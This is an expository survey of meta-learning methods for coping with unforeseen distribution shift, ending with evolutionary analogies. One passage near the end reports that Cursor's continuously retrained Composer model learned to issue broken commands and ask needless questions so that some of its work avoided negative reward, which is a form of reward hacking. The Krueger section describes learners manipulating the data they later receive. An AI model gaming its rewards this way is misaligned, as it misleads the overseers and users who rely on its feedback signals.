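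The adversary can change how often each training task comes up, or it can generate new tasks. To generate them, it uses a network that has learned to summarise each training task as a short list of numbers and to turn such lists back into tasks. Shifting the distribution of the lists produces tasks that were not in the training set. When the training goals all lay inside a circle, allowing the adversary a larger shift put more goals outside the circle.

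On four simulated robot problems, including a four-legged robot looking for a goal and an arm pushing a block, DiAMetR matched or beat RL², VariBAD and a third method. The researchers also fine-tuned the other methods' agents on 250 rounds of the new tasks, which made the comparison fairer. DiAMetR's performance fell as the shift grew, but more slowly than the others'. Choosing among the policies also worked better than fixing a medium or large radius beforehand.

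The designer has to specify the range of radii and a measure of distance. A task generator that has learned from stationary goals adds a further limit, because it can put a goal in a new place but can't make it move. In the published version, Ajay and colleagues assume that the shift is "unknown but within a fixed range". The shift also has to last, because 250 rounds of testing are little use if conditions change again after 20.

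### Training on the hardest tasks

A simpler worst-case objective, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages the loss over only the hardest tasks. At a level of 0.9, it covers the hardest tenth. If 90 tasks have a loss of 1 and ten have a loss of 6, the ordinary average is 1.5 and CVaR at this level is 6. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast and Robust* that as the level approaches 1, the objective becomes the loss on the single worst task.

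Minimising CVaR at level α is also known to protect against shifted distributions in which no task is more than 1/(1 − α) times (ten times for α = 0.9) as common as in training. The designer now specifies a multiplier instead of a radius. A task with zero probability in training still has zero probability after multiplication, so the guarantee does not cover tasks that training could not produce.

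Finding the hardest tasks normally means testing the agent on many tasks and then discarding the easy ones. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, avoid most of that work by predicting which tasks will be hard. Each task has a numerical description, such as the height and phase of a sine wave. Training repeats these steps:

1. Update a small prediction model with the agent's losses on the last batch of tasks.
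2. Draw a larger set of candidate tasks and predict the agent's loss on each, along with the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. Train the agent on the candidates with the highest combination of predicted loss and uncertainty.

On sine waves, the method added 14% to the running time of ordinary training, while testing twice as many tasks and discarding half added about 70%. Its predictions of loss were rough but useful; their correlation with actual loss was 0.4 to 0.8. On five simulated robot problems, the method improved results on the hardest tenth of tasks by over 20% and kept average results close to those of ordinary training. *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025) also reports that training on the hardest tasks improved generalisation, in models of physical systems tested on kinds of input signal absent from training.

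Wang, Xiao and colleagues also tested agents outside their training range. They trained agents to land a simulated lunar lander with engine strengths from 4 to 20, then tested them at strengths from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23. Every method struggled on the hardest of these tasks, though predictive sampling did best on them. The CVaR guarantee doesn't cover tasks outside the training range, but the designers had already identified engine strength as the quantity that varies.

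Concentrating on hard tasks can also hurt performance. In the lander experiment, two other robust methods did worse than ordinary training even on the hardest tenth of tasks, apparently because they kept training on landings that no policy could make. Automatic task design can avoid this by selecting for regret instead of difficulty. When there are too many candidates to choose from, the selected tasks tend to come from one small region. Qu and colleagues reward variety within each batch to prevent this, which lets them choose from 64 times as many candidates as they train on.

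The prediction model also faces distribution shift, because it learns from the agent's past losses while each round of training changes the agent and can change which tasks are hard. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, show that this delay adds an error of up to LηG, where η is the size of the training step, G bounds the gradients and L bounds how fast losses change with the weights. More data from the old agent can't remove this error, so they train a Transformer to predict the next round's losses from the latest ones. If it captures the current trend, the remaining delay error is proportional to η². They report better difficulty estimates and consistent gains in robot control and in language-model training, where the method picks problems that the model is predicted to solve about half the time.

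### Wariness of unfamiliar options

Ordinary meta-training tends towards Bayes-optimal behaviour, as Mikulik and colleagues found on small problems. Such an agent treats Knight's uncertainty as though it were measurable risk, but people often don't. Suppose one urn holds five red and five green marbles, another holds ten in an unknown mixture, and green wins a prize. Many people choose the first urn. A Bayesian could explain this if those people expect the second urn to hold more red marbles than green. That expectation should make them switch urns when red wins, but in the economist Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments they stay with the first, and no single set of probabilities explains both choices.

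In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained agents to behave this way. They first trained 20 networks separately to choose between urns of red, green and white marbles with known payoffs. The networks behaved much the same on these colours but gave different estimates when a new colour appeared, so their disagreement could signal novelty.

The researchers then trained another policy to make the final choice. In the urn experiments, this policy did not see the marbles, only the average and spread of the 20 networks' estimates, so it could not learn rules about particular colours. Its training included blue marbles, which were new to the 20 networks. The policy learned to avoid options on which the networks disagreed when blue marbles lost points, and to seek out those options when blue marbles earned points.

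The final test used yellow marbles, which were new to every part of the system. Agents with bad experience of blue marbles avoided urns with many yellow ones, and agents with good experience preferred those urns. The same thing happened in a grid world where agents collected marbles. The wary agents left more of the new grey marbles alone, but they also collected slightly fewer of the valuable green marbles, because they had to walk around the grey ones to reach them.

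This partly addresses Lehman and colleagues' example of the unknown mushroom, which ordinary training gives an agent no reason to refuse. If some unfamiliar mushrooms in training are poisonous, the agent can learn to refuse unfamiliar mushrooms in general, including varieties the designer never thought of. But the designer sets the reward for the blue marbles, and so determines whether the agent learns to be wary or bold. How well that lesson works later depends on whether new surprises carry similar rewards.

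The system also has to detect when something is new. Disagreement among networks reveals this only if they respond to the new input differently. Twenty networks that had all learned Laplace's rule would agree about a coin that alternates between heads and tails, and none of them would predict the alternation.

### Intervals without probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, builds caution into the decision rule instead of leaving the agent to learn it. A hypothesis can be an unweighted set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the action with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. When the set has one member, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian.

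*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for small problems such as choosing between slot machines. In one test, the first machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities within these intervals before every pull.

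| | Lowest expected reward | Midpoint of the interval | Largest possible loss from not choosing the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Machine 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent compares 0.3 with 0.4 and chooses machine 2. This guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, whatever the mechanism does within the intervals. The agent did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents, but those agents started out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with evenly spread beliefs would compare 0.5 with 0.6 and also choose machine 2. The test shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the intervals don't supply, but it does not show that the worst-case rule does better than a Bayesian agent with a sensible prior.

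The two rules can disagree if we change the intervals. If machine 1's interval is 0.3 to 0.9 and machine 2's is 0.4 to 0.7, the worst-case rule still picks machine 2, but averaging over evenly spread beliefs gives machine 1 the higher value, 0.6 compared with 0.55.

The infra-Bayesian agent keeps choosing machine 2 even if machine 1 pays better every time. That makes sense if an opponent controls the machines and could be setting a trap, but it wastes reward if the odds are stable. The designer must also supply the intervals, and the guarantee of 0.4 no longer holds if machine 2 can actually fall to 0.1.

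### Causal relations between tasks

Another approach is to identify which past experience still applies. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes have similar symptoms, but the body fails to produce insulin in type 1 and responds poorly to insulin in type 2. A system that applies what it learned about one type to the other because the symptoms match may do worse than a system that starts from scratch. Researchers call this negative transfer.

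Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, try to avoid it by placing tasks on a kind of map, where nearby tasks have similar causes. If z is a task's position, the method starts learning the task from weights centred on

θ + Wz

where θ is a starting point common to all tasks and W is a learned matrix that turns positions into adjustments. An ordinary Bayesian meta-learner uses θ alone, so it starts in the same place for every disease.

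A new task has no position yet, and there may be too little data to find one. The method therefore asks an expert questions, such as whether the new disease is more like asthma or more like heart failure. The expert needs medical knowledge but no patient records. Each answer narrows down the position, and the system chooses the questions that should narrow it down the most.

The invariant here is a link between causes and predictions. Mäkinen and colleagues assume that tasks with similar causes have a similar relation between inputs and outcomes, and that causal relations remain stable when other correlations break down. They prove that, under some further conditions, their method suffers no more negative transfer than a single common starting point, provided that

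error in the causal map + error from the expert's answers ≤ C × size of the shift

for some constant C. The guarantee is therefore easiest to satisfy when the new task is far from the old ones. The simulations fit this pattern. With the smallest shift, a map based on ordinary correlations gave the best predictions, because those correlations still held. As the shift grew, it got worse while the causal map's accuracy stayed fairly stable.

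Results on real medical data were mixed. The researchers used records from the UK Biobank, a large health study, to predict diseases that were absent from meta-training. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random patient with the disease above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. With the best of the causal maps, the expert's answers improved predictions of two lung diseases. For heart attacks, the method scored 0.693 with those answers, while a model trained only on heart-attack data scored 0.704. The method reached 0.714 when given positions taken directly from a larger dataset. The expert was simulated and based its answers on that same dataset, which included the target diseases, so real doctors may do better or worse.

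Still, the method can use knowledge gained after the world has changed. In the spring of 2020, doctors could compare COVID-19 with other infections before a hospital had many records of it. Somebody would have to recognise the new disease to ask about it, and the comparison would help only if some earlier disease had similar causes.

### What caution costs

Like an aircraft's extra fuel, an agent's caution can protect it from dangers that nobody specified. In another experiment, Aryal and colleagues measured how much the agent loses by being cautious when there is no danger.

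One machine gives 1 point with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7. In a safe world, the agent only has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 machine also occasionally takes away 1,000 points. Bayesian agents must assign a probability to the world being risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't. The table gives the median total regret for agents that always take the action they currently rate highest.

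| Agent | 99% of worlds risky | 1% of worlds risky |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian with the correct probability | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Bayesian expecting 1% of worlds to be risky | 609.6 | 0.4 |

Caution prevented very large losses when the Bayesian agent badly underestimated the danger. It gave no advantage over a Bayesian agent with the right probability, and it led to high regret in mostly safe worlds. Each pull of the worse machine adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing it 99 times.

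If we treat these medians as typical losses, the cautious agent does better than the over-confident one when more than about 6% of worlds are risky. This favours caution, because a designer may be able to judge that a danger is more common than 6% without having an exact figure. But part of Friedman's argument still applies, since the designer needs at least a rough probability of danger to decide whether caution is worthwhile.

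The experiment also helps the cautious agent by including among its hypotheses a world in which the better machine has a trap. If the trap were in the worse machine, the same caution would lead the agent to it. Caution protects an agent against a danger missing from its hypotheses only if some option remains safe, and someone has to identify that option beforehand. An agent with other food can safely refuse a strange mushroom. A sepsis alarm has no such option, because silence can miss a dying patient and constant alerts can overwhelm the staff. It could pass unfamiliar cases to a doctor, but that would have taken the most staff time in the spring of 2020, when unfamiliar cases were most common.

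Caution can also prevent an agent from learning. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that experience turns ambiguity into ordinary risk, as an agent learns how much reward the unknown marbles give. An agent that always avoids yellow marbles never learns their value, so it will keep avoiding them even if they are the most valuable in the room.

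## Meta-learning that continues after deployment

In nearly all the designs so far, meta-training ends before anyone uses the system. A deployed system can still adapt to new tasks, but it no longer gets better at adapting. Lehman and colleagues criticise this sequence as anticipate-and-train. An obvious response is to keep the outer loop running, so that every task the system encounters in use also changes how it learns the next one.

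### Regret without a task distribution

Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2019), in *Online Meta-Learning*, extended MAML to tasks that arrive one at a time. Each round t has four steps:

1. The learner chooses starting weights θ_t.
2. The world chooses a task with loss L_t.
3. The learner adapts to the task, for example with one gradient step, U_t(θ_t) = θ_t − α∇L_t(θ_t).
4. The learner incurs the loss of the adapted weights, and the next round begins.

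Their algorithm, follow the meta-leader (FTML), starts each task from the weights that would have worked best on all the earlier ones:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises Σ_{k≤t} L_k(U_k(θ))

They measure its performance by regret:

Regret_T = Σ_t L_t(U_t(θ_t)) − min_θ Σ_t L_t(U_t(θ))

The second sum is for a comparison learner that has a single starting point for all T tasks. It chooses that point knowing all the tasks, and may also adapt to each task.

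Finn and colleagues proved that FTML's regret grows at most in proportion to (G²/μ) log T, where T is the number of tasks, G limits the size of the gradients and μ is the smallest curvature of the losses. This bound only doubles between the thousandth task and the millionth, and the average regret per task goes to zero as T grows. The proof requires strongly convex losses whose gradients and curvature change gradually, and adaptation by a single small gradient step. Deep networks don't meet these conditions, but Finn and colleagues also built a practical version of FTML for them.

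Baxter's theorem assumes that all the tasks come from one distribution. This bound holds without any task distribution, even if an opponent picks the tasks, so in that sense the theory does not assume a frozen world. The tasks' losses must still meet the conditions.

The experiments were less demanding. One used 56 tasks made from handwritten digits by varying the background colour, size and rotation. FTML needed less and less data to learn each new task, and it did better than training from scratch or fine-tuning a network trained on all the earlier data. In another experiment, on locating objects in images, it learned many of the 90 tasks from only ten examples each. But the order of the tasks was random, so later tasks did not differ systematically from earlier ones. FTML also stored all the past data, which takes a lot of memory on a long stream.

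### Comparison with a moving target

Low regret only means doing about as well as the comparison learner, which may do badly. *No-regret Non-convex Online Meta-Learning* (2019) therefore lets the comparison learner adapt, because a single fixed model is a poor standard when tasks are very different. Even an adapting comparison learner may do badly if no single starting point suits all the tasks.

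Suppose the tasks are coins whose biases alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. The learner starts each task from an estimate θ, and its loss is the squared distance between its estimate and the coin's bias. It takes one gradient step with α = 0.25, the largest step the theorem allows here. If the gradient is exact, this moves the estimate halfway to the bias and leaves a loss of (θ − bias)²/4. FTML starts from the average of all past biases, which settles near 0.5. From there it reaches 0.35 on the 0.2 coins and 0.65 on the 0.8 coins, and it never gets any closer.

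The table gives total losses over 1,000 tasks for this stream and for one with 500 coins of bias 0.2 followed by 500 of bias 0.8. Each learner begins its first task at 0.5, except the one given each coin's bias in advance.

| Where the learner starts each task | Coins alternate | One change, halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past coins (FTML) | 22.7 | 22.6 |
| Best single start in hindsight (0.5) | 22.5 | 22.5 |
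| Bias of the last coin | 89.9 | 0.1 |
| Bias of the current coin, known in advance | 0 | 0 |

FTML does very well by its own standard, with a regret of about 0.2 or less on both streams. But on the stream with one change, its loss is about 200 times that of a learner that starts from the last coin.

Dynamic regret lets the comparison learner use a different starting point ψ_t for each task, which makes guarantees on it strictly stronger than guarantees against a fixed comparison, as the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) notes. However, *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) recalls that, in the worst case, dynamic regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds unless something restricts how the comparison or the losses can vary. With the coins, for example, if a fair toss decides which kind comes next, no starting point can bring the expected loss per task below 0.0225, while a comparison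 learner that knows every toss loses nothing. Finn and colleagues chose their weaker standard partly for this reason.

The usual restriction is on the path length, the total distance that the comparison learner's starting point moves:

P = Σ_t |ψ_t − ψ_{t−1}|

Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods*, applied this idea to meta-learning. For convex losses, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the average regret within a task is

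(T^(−1/4) + √((1 + P)/T) + V) · √m

where m is the number of examples per task and V is the typical distance between a task's best solution and the comparison learner's starting point for it. The first term vanishes as tasks accumulate, and the second vanishes if P grows more slowly than T. That leaves V, so the guarantee is good when some slowly moving starting point stays close to what each task needs.

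On the stream with one change, the comparison learner can start from the right bias every time and move only 0.6 in total. V is then zero, and the second term is 0.04 after 1,000 tasks. When the coins alternate, starting from the right bias every time requires moving about 599 in total over 1,000 tasks, and the second term stays at 0.77 however long the stream continues. The comparison learner could instead stay at 0.5, but V would then never shrink. Either way, the bound guarantees little. An application to restoring power grids after outages, *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026), likewise assumes that the path length stays below a constant.

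This theory therefore replaces the assumption of a frozen world with that of a world that changes slowly or seldom. This much weaker assumption covers even a single enormous change that nobody foresaw, because the bound limits the total change, whatever its cause. But the losses in that total can all occur within a short period. A hospital sepsis alarm's errors in the spring of 2020 might hardly affect its average over ten years, but they would matter a great deal to the patients admitted that spring.

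### How much of the past to keep

FTML gives every past task the same weight. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on everything seen so far assumes that future tasks will come from the same distribution as past ones. It also points out that, under certain conditions, online meta-learning aims at the same solution as that kind of training, the average of what worked on past tasks. FTML's bound doesn't require tasks to come from a distribution, but the starting point FTML chooses works best if future tasks resemble past ones.

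They compared a learner that trains on all the data so far with one that resets its weights at each new task and trains only on current data. Both made the same number of updates. The scores are averages over the learner's whole lifetime, including the early part of each task:

| Stream of tasks | Current task only | All tasks so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of photograph, from 2004 to 2014 | 46.5% | 68.1% |
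| Five unrelated image collections | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| Ten jobs for a robot arm | 51.4% | 27.4% |

Memory helped a great deal when the photographs changed gradually and hurt when the tasks had little in common, although the robot results varied widely.

Memory gives a learner a head start, but it can also leave it with a permanent compromise between tasks. Lanzillota and colleagues derive the task length at which the two cancel out:

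break-even length = extra loss from starting afresh / extra loss per step from the compromise

If starting from scratch adds 300 to the total loss before the learner catches up, and the compromise adds 0.1 at every step, memory helps only on tasks shorter than 3,000 steps. On the photographs, where the compromise did almost no lasting harm to performance, making each task four times as long reduced the advantage of memory from 22 points to about 10.

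Their alternative is to state the assumption about the future explicitly and train on what the learner expects next. The simplest version trains on a window of recent tasks. If tasks vary within fixed limits, the best window includes all past tasks, and if they move steadily in one direction, it includes only the latest one. For tasks that drift at random, the best window in their simulations was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step and two tasks when each lasted 100 steps.

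A better prediction can help even when a window does not. In the coin example, a learner that starts from the coin before last would have a total loss of 0.05 on the alternating stream. But if the coins came in pairs, two of one kind and then two of the other, it would start from the wrong coin nearly every time, and its total loss would be about 90. Lanzillota and colleagues suggest that a system could learn its model of the future as it goes along, though someone would still have to decide what kinds of pattern that model can represent.

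A network that trains only on recent tasks can also forget what it learned from older ones. *CoMetaPNS* (2026) presents a method for building personalised simulations of the heart when patients' data arrive one after another. Standard meta-learning assumes a stationary distribution of patients and can forget earlier ones in this setting. The method therefore keeps a random sample of past data and mixes it into training, which protects old knowledge by approximating the stationary distribution that standard meta-learning assumes. A finite model can't keep every skill, but it might learn to regain lost ones quickly. Ortega and colleagues propose judging a learner by how quickly it recovers its performance on an old task when the task returns.

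### Meta-learning that nobody planned

An outer loop can also arise without anyone building one. Ortega and colleagues describe accidental meta-learning, in which each stretch of a single stream between returns to the same memory state acts as a separate task. In their example, the memory is in the same state at steps 2, 4, 7 and 10, so the stretches between those steps are tasks of two, three and three observations. A weight update that uses enough of the stream to contain several of these tasks lowers the loss across all of them at once, as a planned outer loop does.

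The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. A memory of 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ states, so a large network might never return to exactly the same one. Ortega and colleagues say that the argument extends to continuous memories, where returning close to an earlier state would presumably be enough. They also assume that the source has a finite number of states and follows a fixed rule from one to the next. Such a source must eventually repeat itself, so the proof still assumes a form of the frozen world.

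*Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026) similarly argues that a practical method with an ordinary objective for learning tasks in sequence already produces a meta-learning structure. By keeping a system up to date, a developer may therefore also be changing how it learns.

### Language models that keep learning in use

A language model can follow a correction for the rest of a conversation, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that the improvement disappears once the feedback is no longer in the model's context. A developer who wants to keep the improvement also has to decide how widely it should apply. A user who asks for a shorter answer may want all answers to be short, or only answers to similar questions.

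One option is to store experience outside the model. *MetaExp* (2026) trains a model once to build up a store of skills, revise it after feedback and use it on later tasks. The weights then stay fixed, and only the store changes. Unlike the memory in standard meta-training, the store carries over from one task to the next, and the model is meant to be able to use it on task distributions absent from training. But how the model manages the store is fixed during training, so the outer loop has still stopped.

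Other systems keep changing the weights. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) updates an agent while it is in use. The agent can't reset the real world to retry a situation, so the system saves its past attempts and trains on them repeatedly. On an adversarial task, these updates helped more with later tasks and caused less forgetting than in-context learning did. *MetaClaw* (2026) combines a growing library of skills with weight updates, though its test tasks simulate real use rather than coming from real users. Personal preferences seem fairly easy to learn this way. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a small model trained on its conversations with a user who liked short, casual answers. It beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in over 95% after 200.

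The best method depends on what has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested language models on new subject areas, facts that had gone out of date, and long-running agent tasks. Methods that change only the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but got worse on future tasks. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing old facts. Online reinforcement learning was best at replacing them, but it could learn the wrong things from noisy rewards. A developer who doesn't know what kind of change is coming therefore can't know in advance which method will work best.

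### How developers update deployed models

Developers still commonly release a fixed set of weights and replace it with a later version. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) attributes this less to the cost of computation than to the loss of certification when weights change. Benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals apply to one specific set of weights, so even a useful update leaves users with a model that nobody has checked.

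Some companies update their models much faster. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrains its coding model Composer on signals from real users and can produce a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours. The company prefers real users because any simulation of them introduces errors. It has used a similar method for Tab, a model that suggests edits as a programmer types, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

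If we treat each coding session as a task, this retraining is close to an outer loop that runs in deployment. The model adapts to a session through its context, and retraining changes how it adapts in later sessions. This does not fully replace ordinary releases, since Composer 2.5 was still a numbered version built on another company's model, Kimi K2.5 (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*).

Fast updates greatly shorten how long a system relies on outdated training. If a popular programming library changes overnight, the model could begin to learn from its users' complaints the same day. Until then, it still relies on its earlier training. The method also requires the change to show up in user feedback soon enough. It works for a rejected edit, but much less well for a security flaw discovered a year later.

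### Rewards for changing the data

A deployed system can also influence the data it later receives. A news recommender built to predict what people click can become more accurate by learning their tastes or by making those tastes easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether meta-learning encourages the second strategy. They call a shift auto-induced when the system's own behaviour causes it. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision warning leads drivers to brake and prevents the crash it predicted.

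In the simplest experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an average squared error of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number but removes its error on the first, for a total of about 1.25.

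Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this trick, because it minimizes only the current round's loss, which the false prediction increases. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. It scores each learner on the last round before the replacement, when a learner that has been predicting over 0.5 already benefits from its earlier predictions.

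In large populations, learners often adopted the trick, even though the loss function had not changed. More frequent replacement made this more likely. Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a game where cooperating lowers an agent's reward now and raises it in the next round. The agents were meant to maximize only the current reward, and without the outer loop they almost always did. A different outer loop also led them to cooperate, but only when it added up rewards over more than one round. Cooperation can also arise without meta-learning. Q-learning, a standard method, kept cooperating in three of five runs without any outer loop, because it did not separate the effects of its current action from those of its previous one.

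The researchers also simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and drove away most types of user faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker recommenders couldn't exploit the feedback effects. Those effects were built into the simulation, so its results can't show how strong they are on a real news site.

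The result complicates the case for leaving the outer loop running, because scoring a system on its later performance rewards it for preventing change as well as for coping with it. A recommender left with only one type of user, for example, would have an easy prediction task and very low regret.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from its manipulation went to another learner. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation. In a real service, it would also be hard to find separate groups of users who do not influence one another.

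Fast retraining has already produced some related behaviour. According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's post, Composer learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Both tactics kept some of the model's work from counting against it, which also changes the data that the next checkpoint learns from. The summary does not report that the model changed what its users wanted.

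## Evolution as a model of preparing for unforeseen change

Biological evolution is an outer loop that has never stopped. Nobody chose its tasks or decided when training should end, yet it has produced organisms that thrive in places where their ancestors never lived. Lehman and colleagues treat evolution as evidence that a search process can prepare for unforeseen change. They think ordinary meta-learning gives a system no reason to prepare for such change.

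Lehman and colleagues' best-known example is the zebra mussel. In the late 1980s, ships carried the mussels from Europe to North America's Great Lakes in their ballast tanks. The mussels spread quickly, outcompeted native species and clogged the pipes that draw water from the lakes. Lehman and colleagues compare this with training a driving system only in the United States and then putting it straight onto British roads, a step that seemed extremely ambitious when they wrote in early 2025.

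It is hard to say how much the mussels' environment changed when they reached the Great Lakes. The species there were unfamiliar, but the lakes had fresh water, drifting food and hard surfaces to cling to, just as the lakes and rivers of Europe did. The move may have been more like drawing a new coin from a familiar distribution than switching to a new kind of source.

### The four conditions

Lehman and colleagues attribute evolution's robustness to four conditions that work together. Each would change a learning system in a different way.

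1. **An open search space.** Evolution can change any part of an organism, including how it learns. In machine learning, the designer usually fixes the network's structure and learning rule, and training changes only the weights. An open search could replace those too. A coin predictor that stores only totals, for example, could acquire a memory for the order of the flips.
2. **Constant diversification.** Evolution keeps producing different ways of making a living. Developers tend to release many copies of one system, so weather that defeats one self-driving car may defeat hundreds on the same day. A varied fleet would be less likely to fail all at once.
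3. **Organisms that create new situations for one another.** Tall trees gave giraffes a new source of food, and early fish with jaws helped drive trilobites into decline. Learning agents that shared a world could supply one another's surprises in the same way, without a designer having to list them.
4. **Persistence as the filter.** A lineage continues only if it survives whatever happens, whether next year or in a million years. Standard reinforcement learning multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1. If γ is 0.99, a loss of 1,000 points that lies 1,000 steps ahead counts as only 0.04 points, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid it.

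Most evolutionary algorithms don't meet these conditions. They look for the best solution to a fixed problem, and competition across the whole population soon makes its members alike. Artificial life simulations such as Avida, in which creatures evolve and compete for resources, come closer. But Lehman and colleagues say we still don't know how to build a world that keeps producing new kinds of creature for as long as nature has.

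The four conditions are a hypothesis based on a single history of life, which nobody can rerun with one condition removed. Smaller experiments can still test whether evolution makes populations better at adapting, and to which changes.

### Simulated evolution with changing goals

In *Facilitated Variation* (2008), Parter, Kashtan and Alon evolved simulated circuits with four inputs and up to twelve logic gates. The goal was to compute a rule such as "x and y differ, or w and z differ". This goal stayed the same for 100,000 generations in some populations and changed every 20 generations in others. Each change altered only one part of the rule, so "x and y differ" might become "x and y are equal". The researchers ran the same comparison on simulated RNA molecules, where the goal was to fold into a given shape.

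Evolution under changing goals resembles meta-training. Mutation and selection towards the current goal act as the inner loop, and the long history of changing goals acts as the outer loop. *How evolution learns to generalise* draws the same parallel between evolvability (the capacity to produce useful new variation) and generalisation in learning systems.

The populations with changing goals became very good at switching. They often met a familiar goal within a single generation, through one or two mutations, while populations from a fixed goal took about twelve times as many generations. To test them on unfamiliar goals, the researchers mixed the two kinds of population in equal numbers and recorded whose descendants took over:

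| New goal | Circuits: contests won by the changing-goal population | RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar parts in a new combination | About 75% | About 68% |
| One part never seen before | About 70% | No clear advantage in speed of adaptation |
| Chosen at random | About 50% | – |

The advantage therefore extended to goals that no ancestor had met, as long as they divided into parts in the same way as earlier goals. It disappeared on random goals. When the goals during evolution also varied at random, the populations usually found no good way to switch between them. One would expect these limits of a meta-learner, because the populations had learned what their tasks had in common, and this helped only with new tasks that shared it.

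Populations with changing goals had less genetic variation than the others, which also raises doubts about how much diversification helped them adapt. Parter and colleagues conclude that the ability to adapt quickly lay within each genome, where a single mutation could change one part of the circuit without changing the rest. They expect that more complex models might show more variation.

The ability declined within a few tens of generations when the researchers fixed the goal and slightly favoured smaller circuits, because adaptable circuits usually needed more gates than the best specialised ones. Networks in the in-context learning experiments similarly lost their general rules when they continued to train on the same tasks.

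### Bacteria that evolved to mutate

Living cells can acquire the same kind of readiness. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) worked with a bacterium that has two forms. One makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of the liquid, and the other makes none and lives off the mat. Each form creates conditions that favour the other.

The researchers started a tube from a single colony of one form and waited three or six days for mutants of the other form to appear. If they found one, they used it to start the next tube, where its descendants had to change back. If they found none, the lineage was extinct, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage replaced it. The experiment had four populations of eight lineages each.

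One population died out at the 48th change. In two others, the winning lineages had lost a DNA repair gene, which raised mutation rates at least 300-fold. The fourth evolved a more precise mechanism, in which a seven-letter sequence near the start of one gene had doubled. Because cells read genes three letters at a time, the extra seven letters garble everything after them and switch the gene off. Removing them switches it back on. Repeated sequences are prone to copying errors, so each further copy made switching more likely. With five extra copies, this kind of mutation occurred in the gene more than 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor. As lineages came to rely on this mechanism, the extinction rate fell from 26% to 10% per change.

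A statement from the Max Planck Society quotes Rainey as saying that evolution can gain "what appears to be 'foresight'". The word "foresight" needs its quotation marks because the cells faced the same two states in turn throughout the experiment. Barnett and colleagues write that the process depends on recurring challenges, and they call their set-up contrived. The equivalent in the coin examples would be a predictor trained in a world with only two coins.

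Two other results suggest that readiness for a recurring change can have wider benefits. In a follow-up, 32 lineages with one extra copy had to switch every day, in populations 30 times smaller. Lineages that made the first switch by dropping the copy all died out at the next one. After ten switches, the lineages carried an average of eight extra copies, so the mechanism had adjusted to faster change. In the main experiment, lineages with the switch also got a head start on other problems, because dealing quickly with a familiar change left them more time to adapt to something else. Changes made through the repeated sequence came with an additional mutation 21% of the time, compared with 6% for other changes, and some of these extra mutations improved growth.

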